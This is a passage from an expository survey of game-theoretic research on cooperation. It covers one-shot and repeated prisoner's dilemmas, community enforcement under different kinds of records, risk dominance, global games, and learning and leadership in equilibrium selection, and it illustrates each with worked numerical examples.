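Suppose outside options are spread evenly between 0 and 1.1. One person in eleven has an option worth more than 1 and defects whatever the partner does. If everyone else cooperated, the chance of a cooperative partner would be 91%, so people with options above 0.91 would defect too. That lowers the chance to 83%, so more people defect, and so on. The cutoff equation becomes d = d/1.1, whose only solution is 0. Jelnov and colleagues prove that full defection is the only equilibrium of a single meeting whenever F(d) is below d for every d between 0 and 1.

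This game has only one equilibrium, even though fear outweighs temptation for everyone and actions are strategic complements. Each additional percentage point of expected cooperation raises actual cooperation by only 0.91 points, which is too little to support a second equilibrium.

A possible second meeting with the same partner changes this. Suppose it takes place with probability δ, and people cooperate in it only if both cooperated the first time. For options spread evenly between 0 and B, Jelnov and colleagues find that a player then cooperates in the first meeting if her option is at most

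d = (1 + δ − B)/δ,

provided that B is between 1 and 1 + δ. For B = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and about 73% of people cooperate in the first meeting.

We can check this with a player whose option is exactly 0.8. If she cooperates, she has a 72.7% chance of earning 1 now and another 1 if there is a second meeting, for an expected total of 1.5. Otherwise, she gets nothing now and takes her option in any second meeting, for an expected total of 0.4. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.727 × 1.5 + 0.273 × 0.4 = 1.2. If she defects, she gets 0.8 now and 0.8 in any second meeting, which is also worth 1.2 in expectation, so she is indifferent, as a player at the cutoff should be.

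When both players cooperate in the first meeting, each learns that the other's option is at most 0.8. Neither then has to worry that the other would always defect, so continuing to cooperate is an equilibrium of the second meeting. Defecting is also an equilibrium. If players expect to defect in the second meeting, cooperating in the first brings them no later benefit, and they all defect from the start.

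Two more equilibria exist with the same numbers, and they differ in how people respond when only one player cooperated in the first meeting. In one, the cooperator tries again, and the partner now cooperates too unless their option is above 1. The first cutoff is then only about 0.58, because people can defect first and still get a second chance. Under this forgiving rule, 53% of people cooperate in the first meeting instead of 73%, but 68% of pairs cooperate in the second instead of 53%. The other equilibrium is partly forgiving and has a first cutoff of about 0.56.

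Even an unlikely second meeting can support cooperation if few people have options above 1. If options go up to 1.01, a 5% chance of meeting again is enough for a first cutoff of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

### Which ingredient creates the multiplicity?

| Model | What is private | A player cooperates if | What allows several equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashidate | Altruism α | α is high enough for the expected q | Being cheated costs more than cheating gains, and people are similar enough |
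| Lukyanov and Li | Exploitation loss ℓ | ℓ is low enough for the expected p | Some losses exceed b − 1, and the honest share is in a middle range |
| Jelnov and colleagues | Outside option d | d is at most F(d) in one meeting, or (1 + δ − B)/δ in the first of two | The first meeting reveals something about the partner and affects the second |
| Li and Lukyanov | Exploitation loss ℓ | ℓ is at most T(x) | Future partners reward a clear record |

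Self-fulfilling cutoffs therefore do not need a reputation. Two strangers who meet once can have more than one equilibrium if each would lose more from being cheated than they would gain from cheating. A large temptation removes this possibility in both one-shot dilemmas, because expecting a partner to cooperate then becomes a reason to cheat. For several equilibria to exist at high b, the reward for cooperating must come from someone other than the current partner, or from that partner at a later meeting. The record model provides such a reward with a single bit of information.

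## When does a large temptation rule out cooperation altogether?

In Li and Lukyanov's model, raising the temptation payoff b never removes the equilibrium in which every strategic young player cooperates. But each player in that model has only two encounters, and a stigma marks exactly those who cheated a cooperator. In a large population whose members meet new partners many times, the effect of b depends on what partners can see about each other, and with some kinds of record, universal defection is the only equilibrium once b passes a limit.

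### Punishment that spreads through a town

Suppose that traders meet a random partner in each round, cannot recognize one another and keep no records. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that they can still cooperate under the threat of contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector starts to defect against everybody.

In a town of 1,000 people, a cheat turns one partner into a defector. There are two defectors in the next round, then about four, then about eight, so roughly ten rounds pass before most of the town defects. Until then, the cheat mostly meets cooperators and earns b from each. If this lasts n rounds, cheating is worth b(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) and cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

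δⁿ ≥ 1 − 1/b.

With n = 1, this is the condition for a fixed partner who plays grim trigger. If b = 3, δ must be at least 2/3 with a fixed partner, about 0.96 in a town of 1,000 and about 0.98 in a population of a million. Because the number of defectors doubles so quickly, players in a population a thousand times larger need to be only slightly more patient.

People must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A patient trader who meets the first defector knows that almost everyone else still cooperates. If she starts defecting too, she gains a little now but speeds up the collapse of cooperation, so she may prefer to keep cooperating. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) notes that Kandori's simple version therefore needs a large exploitation loss ℓ, which must grow without limit as δ approaches 1.

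Ellison removed this requirement by making the punishment milder. Everyone can return to cooperation when a random event that they all observe occurs, or the rounds can be divided into separate sequences so that a defection affects only, say, every tenth round after it. Ellison chose the severity so that a player is exactly indifferent about starting to defect while everyone else cooperates. Once others have started defecting, the player has less cooperation left to protect and so prefers to defect too.

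### Why a few committed defectors undo contagion

Ellison also pointed out that if a large population contains even one person who always defects, people will conclude that contagion has probably begun, even if they have not met a defector for a long time. They then have no reason to go on cooperating.

Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a more general result in 2020, which Wolitzky explains in the survey of cooperation in large societies. Suppose each player independently has a small chance, such as 1%, of being someone who always defects. If the population is large enough and anonymous, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is close to the payoff from universal defection, however patient the players are.

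To see why, take 10,000 players, of whom 100 happen to be committed defectors. If one strategic player also defects in every round, the population behaves as if it had 101 committed defectors. Having 100 committed defectors is almost as likely as having 101, at about 4% each, so the other players' behavior cannot depend much on the difference. Always defecting therefore goes almost unpunished, and defecting earns more than cooperating in each meeting. An equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much as always defecting, which is possible only if it also defects nearly all the time.

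The result extends to players who recognize each other, provided that each pair meets only rarely, since pairs who meet often can play grim trigger with each other. Each round, a player learns only what one partner did, so keeping track of N people takes about N rounds, and by then a punishment is too far away to deter anyone. Gossip can solve this problem. If partners first tell each other what they think of everyone else, each learns about the whole population at every meeting, and patient players can cooperate again.

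### When people see only what a partner did

A record also gives people information about individuals. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) let each player see a few of the partner's past actions, drawn at random. The population is infinite, and players care equally about all rounds. A tiny share of players are committed to fixed strategies, and at least one of these strategies sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, whatever the player sees. Heller and Mohlin study the equilibria that remain as this share shrinks toward zero. Like Wolitzky, they require that b be less than 2 + ℓ.

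Universal defection is always an equilibrium in this model, however many past actions players see. If ordinary players defect against everyone, only committed players could reward a good record, and there are too few of them to make cooperating worthwhile.

If b − 1 is larger than ℓ, universal defection is the only equilibrium. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, b = 3.3 and ℓ = 1.7, so a player gains 2.3 by defecting against a cooperator and 1.7 by defecting against a defector. Later partners see only that she defected, so the damage to her record is the same in both cases. If she defects only some of the time, she does best to defect against the partners most likely to cooperate, who are those with the fewest past defections. If everyone does this, players with good records face more defection. Someone who always defects then meets at least as much cooperation as anyone else and also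 gains by defecting in every meeting, so nobody has a reason to cooperate.

This argument needs the committed players because they make past defections a sign of future ones. Heller and Mohlin note that without them, full cooperation can be an equilibrium for any b in their range, through strategies that keep everyone indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The argument also assumes that a player's choice depends only on what she sees about her partner. If she can also use her own history and the date, the result rules out only full cooperation.

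If b − 1 is smaller than ℓ and players see at least two past actions, full cooperation is also an equilibrium. Ordinary players cooperate with partners who show no defections and defect against those who show two or more. When they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate. Both responses are needed because if everyone overlooked a single defection, a player could profit by defecting so rarely that hardly anyone would see two. If everyone punished a single defection, each one would cause two more on average, because two later partners would see it, and cooperation would collapse.

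Heller and Mohlin calculate the right balance for b = 2 and ℓ = 3, with players who see two actions and committed players who choose at random. Of the partners who show one defection, a third are committed and two thirds are ordinary players who were punishing someone. The chance that such a partner defects is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and defecting against them brings an immediate gain of

1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 1 = 4/3.

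On average, two later partners will see this defection. Each punishment gives the player −3 instead of 1, a loss of 4. If a share q of ordinary players punish a single defection, the expected loss is 2q × 4 = 8q. The gain and the loss are equal when q = 1/6, so one ordinary player in six punishes a single defection.

### When people also see what was done to the partner

Heller and Mohlin then add information about the other side of each past meeting. In one version, players see both actions. In another, they see only whether there was a conflict, meaning that at least one side defected. In both versions, cooperation is an equilibrium if

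b − 1 < (1 + ℓ)/2,

and not if b − 1 is larger than the right-hand side. A cooperator loses 1 + ℓ when the partner defects instead of cooperating, so the gain from cheating must be less than half the victim's loss.

Suppose b = 3.5 and ℓ = 3, and players see only conflicts. Cheating a cooperator gains 2.5, and each later partner who punishes the cheat lowers his payoff by 4, so cheating is unattractive only if it leads to at least 2.5/4 = 0.625 punishments on average. Observers cannot tell the cheat from the victim, so they punish both equally often. One defection therefore leads to at least 1.25 others, and defection spreads until nearly everyone defects. If b is 2 instead, players can deter cheating with fewer than 0.5 punishments per person, so each defection leads to less than one other and defection dies out.

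When players see both actions, they can tell the cheat from the victim, but the limit is the same. If b − 1 is above the limit, cheats need so much punishment that most people seen defecting against a cooperator are ordinary players who were punishing someone. A pair who defected against each other is more likely to include a committed player. Mutual defection is therefore the worse sign, and players defect against anyone whose record shows it. Defecting against a defector then damages a player's record more than cheating a cooperator does, so players lose the incentive to treat defectors and cooperators differently.

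Seeing more can therefore make cooperation possible or impossible. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.2, the gain from cheating a cooperator is 0.5. This is more than ℓ, so cooperation is impossible if players see only the partner's actions, but it is less than 0.6, half the victim's loss, so cooperation is possible if they see both sides' actions. With b = 3.5 and ℓ = 3, cooperation is possible if players see only the partner's actions but impossible if they see both sides' actions.

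Cooperation survives the largest temptations when part of the past is hidden. In a third version, players learn what a partner did only in meetings where the partner's opponent cooperated. Defecting against a defector therefore stays off a player's record, and cooperation is an equilibrium for every b below 2 + ℓ. Li and Lukyanov's stigma follows the same principle, and their model allows full cooperation even when b − 1 is larger than every strategic player's ℓ. With such payoffs, Heller and Mohlin find only defection when players see only a partner's actions.

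### Why a larger exploitation loss can help

Clark and colleagues' 2021 paper on record-keeping covers similar questions, but without committed players. Its players have random lifespans and see each other's full records, which sometimes contain errors. Clark and colleagues ask whether the cooperation rate can approach 100% as lives become long and errors rare, counting only strict equilibria, in which every player has a single best choice in every meeting.

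If records show both players' actions, cooperation can approach 100% in every Prisoner's Dilemma, however large b is. In one arrangement, players start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. If either player is in bad standing, both defect. Mutual defection does not affect anyone's standing, so players can punish without losing their good standing. After a one-sided defection, both players lose good standing, including the victim, but this rarely happens if errors are rare.

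If records show only a player's own actions, each defection has the same later cost, whoever the partner was. Let this cost be v. A player cooperates with a cooperator if v is more than b − 1 and defects against a defector if v is less than ℓ. She can do both only if

b − 1 < v < ℓ.

With b = 2.5 and ℓ = 1, no value of v makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. To deter her from cheating a cooperator, v must be above 1.5, but then she also prefers to cooperate with a known defector, because defecting would save her only 1. Her behavior therefore never depends on her partner's record. If this is true of everyone, a good record brings no benefit, so players always defect. With a larger exploitation loss of ℓ = 2, defecting against a defector saves her 2, so any v between 1.5 and 2 makes her cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors.

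This is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient, because punishments can multiply. When two players with known records meet and one has a bad record, both defect, so the offender loses only the 1 that mutual cooperation would have brought. To take away a gain of b − 1, a defection must lead to b − 1 such meetings, each of which also puts a defection on the partner's record. If b = 1.5, a defection leads to 0.5 others, which lead to 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two including the original. If b = 2.5, it leads to 1.5 others, then 2.25, and the number keeps growing.

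When b is 2 or more, a society can stop this growth only if some players cooperate even with known defectors. Clark and colleagues (2019) describe a strategy in which most players cooperate with anyone who has fewer than a certain number of recorded defections. Players close to this limit cooperate with everyone, because they would permanently lose their standing with one more defection. They lose ℓ each time they meet a defector, but their partners' punishments do not add defections to their own records.

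Let s be the share of such unconditional cooperators and p the share of players who cooperate only with partners who will cooperate. Since a permanent defector earns b from each unconditional cooperator and nothing from anyone else, bs must be less than 1, or new players would choose to defect for life. The other condition that Clark and colleagues derive is

p + s(ℓ − b + 1) > b − 1.

The left side is roughly the payoff that players lose later for each recorded defection, which must be larger than the gain from cheating. Since p is at most 1 − s, the left side is at most 1 + s(ℓ − b). If b is at least 2, this can exceed b − 1 only if ℓ is larger than b. In that case, because s is below 1/b, the left side is less than ℓ/b. Cooperation with b ≥ 2 therefore requires

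ℓ > b(b − 1).

Cooperation can approach 100% if b < 2 and ℓ > b − 1, or if ℓ > b(b − 1). Otherwise, players always defect. This result also assumes that partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperating would be self-enforcing and better for both.

With b = 2.5, cooperation requires ℓ > 3.75. At ℓ = 2, people are willing to punish, but the punishments multiply and cooperation fails. At ℓ = 4, almost everyone can cooperate almost all the time. The smallest ℓ that allows cooperation jumps from about 1 to about 2 as b rises past 2. The limit on b also depends on errors. With perfect records, grim trigger can sustain cooperation for some payoffs beyond these limits, because nobody ever has to punish.

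The problem arises because players use defection both to cheat and to punish. Clark and colleagues show that it disappears if players can refuse to deal and refusing gives both sides no more than mutual defection does but more than a cheated cooperator gets. A buyer gains nothing by walking away from an honest supplier, so a record can ignore refusals without encouraging players to misuse them. Records of a player's own actions are then enough to support cooperation even when b is large.

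### What each kind of record allows

The table applies the conditions to three sets of payoffs. Universal defection is an equilibrium in every case, so "yes" means that cooperation is also an equilibrium.

| Model | What players see about a partner | Condition for cooperation | b = 1.5, ℓ = 0.2 | b = 2, ℓ = 3 | b = 3.5, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heller and Mohlin | Two or more of the partner's actions | b − 1 < ℓ | no | yes | yes |
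| Heller and Mohlin | Conflicts, or both players' actions | b − 1 < (1 + ℓ)/2 | yes | yes | no |
| Heller and Mohlin | Actions against cooperators only | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Clark and colleagues | All of the partner's actions | b − 1 < ℓ and b < 2, or ℓ > b(b − 1) | no | yes | no |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players' actions in all meetings | none | yes | yes | yes |

The two models give different results for b = 3.5 and ℓ = 3 when players see only their partner's actions. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player sees a private sample, so an offender does not know that a partner is about to punish him and usually cooperates. He then loses 1 + ℓ = 4 from each punishment. In Clark and colleagues' model, players see each other's records, so the offender defects too and loses only 1. Deterring him therefore takes more punishments, and each one damages both players' records. A larger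 ℓ helps sustain cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model because it makes punishing more attractive and increases the offender's loss from each punishment.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about records of both players' actions. Heller and Mohlin's players see a few raw outcomes and have to guess whether a partner is committed to defecting. In Clark and colleagues' model, everyone uses the same strategy and sees the whole record, so players can tell from a partner's standing exactly what to expect.

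### When players can edit their own records

All of these results assume that people cannot change their records. Pei (2026) drops this assumption in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*. In the 2024 version, each meeting produces a signal about what a player did, and the player can erase it before anyone else sees it. Pei's example is a restaurant that pays a customer to remove a bad review. Partners see the remaining signals but not the number of meetings, so they cannot tell whether any signals are missing.

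Long-lived players then almost never cooperate, however patient they are, because a player can always keep her current record by erasing the latest signal. The value of her future therefore never falls, so she will cooperate only if doing so raises it, and it can rise only so far.

Suppose b = 2, ℓ = 1 and players value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of one today. Since payoffs per round are between −1 and 2, the value of future payoffs is between −10 and 20. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff today by at least 1, so it must raise the value of her future payoffs by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. That value can rise by at most 30 in total, so she cooperates at most 27 times on average, however long she lives. If lives last 1,000 rounds on average, she cooperates in less than 3% of rounds.

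With lifespans of intermediate length, some cooperation is possible, but only if b − 1 is larger than ℓ. In Pei's construction, juniors are players who have never cooperated, and seniors have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect against everyone, juniors always cooperate with seniors, and juniors sometimes cooperate with each other. A junior loses ℓ by cooperating with a senior, which is less than the b − 1 she loses by cooperating with someone who cooperates. Juniors can therefore be willing to cooperate with seniors but sometimes defect against each other, and their cooperation with seniors makes it worthwhile to become one. If players live too long, there are too many seniors relative to juniors for this to work.

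Players with the best records always defect because they have nothing more to gain. If b − 1 is at most ℓ, anyone willing to cooperate with someone sure to defect is at least as willing to cooperate with everyone else, so players with the best records receive no more cooperation than those with the worst, and seniority brings no reward. Pei shows that cooperation is then impossible in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. A temptation larger than ℓ is therefore necessary for this kind of cooperation when players can erase signals, but it rules out cooperation when they cannot and partners see only their actions.

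In the published version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, whether players with intermediate lifespans can cooperate also depends on whether players add or remove signals. In the 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues find that if players can avoid having their actions recorded, always defecting is the only strict equilibrium. They also find that if players can invent records of meetings that never happened, a system cannot reward recorded cooperation, because everyone would fake it, but it can still count defections, which nobody wants to invent.

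## How does game theory choose among several equilibria?

Universal defection was an equilibrium under every kind of record in the last comparison, often alongside cooperation. Defection and cooperation are also both equilibria for two fixed partners who are patient enough. Game theorists have several ways to predict which equilibrium players will reach. With a fixed partner, they usually begin by asking how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk.

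### How much trust does cooperation need?

Suppose again that a supplier and a buyer trade repeatedly. The supplier thinks the buyer plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, and she chooses between the same two plans. Let g = b − 1 be the extra gain from cheating. Her total payoffs over the partnership are as follows.

| Supplier's plan | Buyer plays grim trigger | Buyer always defects |
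|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

If she plays grim trigger against a permanent defector, she loses ℓ in the first round and defects from then on. Grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Moving everything that depends on the buyer's cooperation to one side gives

p × [1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g] ≥ (1 − p)ℓ.

The bracket is what she would give up by cheating a cooperative buyer, and ℓ is what she risks by trusting the wrong one. Solving for p gives the critical belief, the lowest probability at which trying to cooperate pays:

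p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [δ − (1 − δ)(g − ℓ)].

Blonski and Spagnolo first proposed this measure, according to *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024). It is also called the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because always defecting is the better plan for every belief between 0 and p*.

In an experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, the payoffs in the units used here were g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, so b = 3.57. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if δ is at least 2.57/3.57, or 0.72. At δ = 0.75, a partnership lasts four rounds on average. Two players of grim trigger earn 4 each, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 3.57. The supplier therefore gains only 0.43 by trusting a buyer who cooperates and loses 1.86 by trusting one who cheats. Trusting is worthwhile only if the probability that the buyer will cooperate exceeds p*, which is about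 0.81. At δ = 0.9, the gain from justified trust rises to 10 − 3.57 = 6.43, and p* falls to about 0.22.

| δ | Average number of rounds | Critical belief p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.10 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every row, but in the first row a player has to be certain that her partner will cooperate, while in the last a 10% chance is enough. The critical belief depends on the loss ℓ as well as on patience. If ℓ were 0.5 instead of 1.86, the critical belief at δ = 0.75 would be 0.54.

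The calculation covers only two of the many plans a player could follow. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, earns the same as grim trigger against both kinds of buyer, so it has the same critical belief. A more forgiving plan, such as cooperating twice before giving up, loses more to a permanent defector. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, found that for many combinations of payoffs and patience, always defecting risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium, so switching to another cooperative plan would not help in those cases.

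Boczoń and colleagues study groups in which cooperation succeeds only if all members cooperate. In a larger group, a player who thinks the others decide independently must be more confident that each of them will cooperate. If each of three others cooperates with probability p, the chance that all three do is p³. With a critical belief of 0.22 for the group as a whole, she must therefore think each of them 61% likely to cooperate. If she thinks they will all do the same thing, 22% is enough.

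### Why one half?

The critical belief is a measure of how much trust a player needs, and it leaves open how much she has. Risk dominance fills the gap by supposing that each plan is equally likely. Cooperation is then the better choice if p* is at most 1/2. Putting p = 1/2 into the inequality gives 1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g ≥ ℓ, or

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

For g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, the threshold is about 0.82. Between 0.72 and 0.82, cooperation is an equilibrium but always defecting is risk-dominant. A partnership must last at least b rounds on average (3.57 here) for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and at least b + ℓ rounds (5.43 here) for it to be risk-dominant.

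One half is a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about the partner, but there is no reason why a real supplier should know nothing. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same threshold without assuming any belief. They listed axioms, or properties that a sensible rule for predicting cooperation should have, and proved that only one rule has them all. In the units used here, the axioms are:

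- Changing the units or the zero point of the payoffs does not change the prediction.
- If mutual cooperation gives the largest joint payoff, there is some level of δ above which players cooperate and below which they do not.
- As ℓ grows without limit, this level approaches 1. As ℓ approaches 0, it approaches the ordinary condition for equilibrium, g/(1 + g).
- The value of mutual cooperation, the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated enter the rule as separate terms that are added together.
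- The gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated have equal weight, so swapping their values does not change the prediction.

These lead to the threshold roughly as follows. When ℓ is 0, the condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) is the same as δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which compares the value of future cooperation with the gain from cheating. If the loss ℓ is added with the same weight as the gain, the condition becomes δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, which is the risk-dominance threshold.

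The equal-weight axiom is the most questionable. A small firm might weigh ℓ much more heavily than g if a single unpaid invoice could ruin it. The axioms also apply to games, not strategies, so they don't explain how players in a cooperative partnership behave.

Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, describes a strategy called Semi-Grim for players who remember only the last round. They cooperate with a high probability s₂ if both players cooperated, an intermediate probability s₁ if only one did, and a low probability s₀ if neither did. After a one-sided defection, the defector and the victim are equally likely to cooperate, hence the "no reciprocity" in the title.

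A player randomizes in this way only if cooperating and defecting are equally good. Let V₂, V₁ and V₀ be the value of the rest of the partnership after a round with two, one or no cooperators.

- If the partner cooperates, indifference requires 1 + δV₂ = 1 + g + δV₁, so δ(V₂ − V₁) = g.
- If the partner defects, it requires −ℓ + δV₁ = δV₀, so δ(V₁ − V₀) = ℓ.

Adding these gives δ(V₂ − V₀) = g + ℓ. The only reason V₂ is larger than V₀ is that the partner is more likely to cooperate, and a partner's cooperation is worth 1 + g + ℓ in total. (It brings 1 + g instead of 0 to a player who defects, and improves the future by a further ℓ.) Therefore

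s₂ − s₀ = (g + ℓ) / [δ(1 + g + ℓ)].

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so δ must be at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which is the same threshold as before. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the difference must be 0.91. For example, players could always cooperate after mutual cooperation, 47% of the time after a one-sided defection, and 9% of the time after mutual defection. At δ = 0.75, the difference would have to be 1.09, which is impossible.

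Breitmoser (2013), in a later version of the paper, derives the strategy from two requirements. An equilibrium should survive if players occasionally misjudge which action gives the higher payoff, and also if they sometimes forget what happened in the last round. Such an equilibrium exists only if δ reaches the threshold, and it is Semi-Grim. The loss ℓ matters because players who randomize sometimes cooperate alone, which never happens in a grim-trigger equilibrium.

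Breitmoser's result is about which equilibria exist. Always defecting is still an equilibrium above the threshold, so the result alone doesn't explain why players would move to Semi-Grim once it becomes available.

### Small private doubts about payoffs

The arguments so far assume that both players know the payoffs exactly, and that each knows the other knows them. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that multiple equilibria can depend on this assumption. In a global game, each player instead gets a slightly different private signal of the payoffs.

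Yildiz's *Global Games* uses a simple partnership game as a teaching example. Two people decide whether to invest in a project of quality θ. A person who invests gets θ if the partner also invests and θ − 1 if not, and a person who stays out gets 0. If θ is above 1, each should invest regardless of what the other does, and if θ is below 0, neither should invest. If θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out.

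Now suppose each person sees θ with a small private error, and that any value of θ in a wide range is equally likely beforehand. Someone whose signal is below 0 stays out. Someone whose signal is just above 0 thinks her partner's signal is about equally likely to be higher or lower than her own. The partner therefore stays out with a probability of about one half, and her expected payoff from investing is about θ − 1/2, which is negative, so she stays out too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher signals, and so on up to 1/2. Similar reasoning, working downward from signals above 1, shows that everybody with a signal above 1/2 invests, so only one equilibrium remains.

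If both partners knew that θ was 0.3, investing together would be an equilibrium that earns each of them 0.3. With private signals they stay out, however small the errors in those signals are. The dividing line of 1/2 is also where investing becomes risk-dominant, and Carlsson and van Damme found the same in a general class of two-player, two-action games. Here the belief of one half follows from the uncertainty and does not have to be assumed.

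Chassang applied the idea to lasting relationships in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (2007) and published the analysis as *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (2010). In each period, two partners decide whether to stay or leave, and the relationship ends when either leaves. The payoff from staying varies over time, and each partner observes current conditions with a small private error. Grim trigger fits this form because the first defection ends cooperation for good.

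We can treat each period as a one-shot game by adding the value of the future relationship to today's payoffs. Private signals then select the risk-dominant choice. But the value of the future depends on how often the partners expect to stay together later. If they expect a lasting relationship, staying is risk-dominant under more conditions, which makes the relationship last, whereas if they expect it to end soon, they leave sooner. Private signals therefore select one outcome for each expectation about the future, but more than one expectation can be correct, so several equilibria can remain.

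In one of Chassang's examples, the value of the partnership could be anywhere from 5.3 to 9.9 when both partners saw the conditions exactly. When each partner saw them with a tiny private error, the only possible value was 7.4. When Chassang made conditions vary less from period to period, there were three equilibria even with private errors. Two were stable, with values of 5.2 and 9.5, and the one between them was unstable, like the tipping cutoff.

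For payoffs that hardly vary, Chassang derived a simple test. Cooperation survives small private doubts if its future value exceeds the gain from cheating plus the loss from being cheated alone:

δ/(1 − δ) > g + ℓ.

This is the risk-dominance threshold again. At δ = 0.9 the left side is 9 and the right side is 4.43, so cooperation survives. At δ = 0.75 the left side is 3, so only immediate defection survives. Immediate defection also survives above the threshold, so private doubts can rule out cooperation between impatient partners but do not guarantee it between patient ones.

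Including the fear of being cheated can also reverse a prediction. Chassang asks whether wealth helps people cooperate on a project that raises their income. Suppose the project adds 1 to each partner's income, cheating adds 2 once, being cheated costs 3 once, and utility is the logarithm of income. If only the gain from cheating matters, a person with an income of 5 needs a δ of at least 0.46 and one with an income of 100 needs 0.50, so wealth makes cooperation slightly harder. If the fear of being cheated also matters, the poorer person needs 0.85 and the richer one 0.80, so wealth makes cooperation easier. The loss of 3 is more than half of the poorer person's income, so trusting a partner is a serious risk for them.

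### Learning with rare mistakes

People may also reach an equilibrium by copying what works, without reasoning about signals. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which strategies that do better become more common and each person occasionally picks a strategy at random. These random choices, called mutations, never stop, so the population can always leave one equilibrium for another. Kandori and colleagues examine which equilibrium the population is in most of the time when mutations are rare.

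Suppose ten people pair up, and each chooses either grim trigger or always defecting for the whole partnership. Before the next partnership, each person adopts the plan that does better against the current mix, but makes a random mistake 1% of the time. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, grim trigger is better if more than 22% of the others play it.

If all ten defect, three must try grim trigger at the same moment for cooperation to start. The other seven then switch, because three of their nine possible partners are cooperating. This happens about once in 8,800 periods. To end cooperation, at least eight people must defect by mistake at once, which is more than 20 billion times rarer, so the group cooperates nearly all the time in the long run. At δ = 0.75, where p* is 0.81, the comparison reverses. Two simultaneous mistakes, which occur about once in 230 periods, are enough to end cooperation,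 while nine are needed to restore it.

In the long run, play settles on the equilibrium that is harder to leave, which in games with two strategies is the risk-dominant one. This equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so it takes more mistakes to move players away from it. The reasoning is similar to that for global games, although here no player believes that the opponent is equally likely to choose either strategy.

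The population may take too long to reach the long-run equilibrium for it to matter. In a group of 100 with δ = 0.9, leaving universal defection takes 23 simultaneous mistakes, which would happen about once in 10²⁴ periods, so a community that starts out defecting would in practice stay there. The result also depends on how people make mistakes. If they often misjudge which plan has the higher payoff, a single mistake can start a drift that later misjudgments continue. Change is then much faster, but the population does not always favor the risk-dominant equilibrium.

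### History and visible leaders

If mistakes take that long to move a community, its present behavior depends mostly on its past. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models how the conduct of earlier members can trap later ones. In the model, some agents are always honest, some are always corrupt, and the rest respond to incentives. Employers decide whether to trust each agent, but they see the agent's past only imperfectly and cannot tell new agents from old ones.

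Suppose a temporary shock makes corruption very attractive for one generation. Afterward, the agents who gave in have a good chance of being found out, so honesty no longer brings them trust and they remain corrupt. Employers cannot tell these agents from newcomers, so they distrust everybody. Newcomers then have little to gain from a clean record, so they become corrupt too. Corruption can therefore continue long after everyone affected by the shock has left. A brief anti-corruption campaign may achieve nothing, because the old offenders are still in the group when it ends.

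Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, studied how a community can get out of such a state. In their model, each person plays a coordination game with the previous generation and the next one, choosing a single action for both. Some people are committed to high or low cooperation, and everyone else sees only an imperfect signal of what the previous generation did. Occasionally a person is prominent, meaning that all later generations see exactly what that person did.

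Cooperating can pay for a prominent person when it would not pay for an ordinary one. Suppose that high cooperation pays if the chance of meeting it is above 50%, that the next generation counts for 60% of the payoff and the previous one for 40%, and that 10% of people always choose high cooperation and another 10% always choose low. In a community that expects low cooperation, an ordinary person who chooses high meets it only 10% of the time in both generations, because the next one might not notice her choice or might take it for an error. If she is prominent and later generations respond to what she did, the next generation cooperates 90% of the time. Her average chance of meeting high cooperation is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 90% = 58%, so cooperating pays for her. It also pays for her successors, who know for certain that she cooperated.

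The same visibility allows a prominent person to end a cooperative norm. Leadership also depends on expectations, because a leader has followers only if each successor thinks that the next will also treat the leader's action as a new start. Visibility makes that expectation easier to share but does not guarantee it. Acemoglu and Jackson found that leaders matter less in communities whose members care mostly about the past. In those communities, history alone determines whether cooperation is high or low.

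Leadership can also fail if people can leave. Economists have long known that a patient player whom everyone watches can often get her way by building a reputation for a fixed course of action. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) proves that this can fail when the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good, because others may leave before the reputation forms.

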